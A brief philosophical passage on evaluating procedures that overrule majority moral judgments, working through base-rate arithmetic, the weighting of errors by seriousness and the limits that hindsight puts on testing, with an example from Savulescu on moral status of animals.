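Suppose that 10 of 100 majority judgments are wrong. A procedure that corrects 80% of the wrong ones and reverses 10% of the right ones will fix eight judgments and spoil nine. The test should therefore include cases where the majority was right and a confident minority was wrong. Even then, counting errors ignores how serious each one is, and fixing eight judgments about slavery might be worth spoiling nine about table manners.

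Hindsight also limits this test. People who know the answers can design a procedure that gets slavery and infant exposure right but has no special ability to find new errors. They also can't test it on errors that nobody has recognized. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that future people may see our habit of putting humans before animals as a prejudice. If a procedure overruled that preference today, people would disagree about whether the change was a correction.
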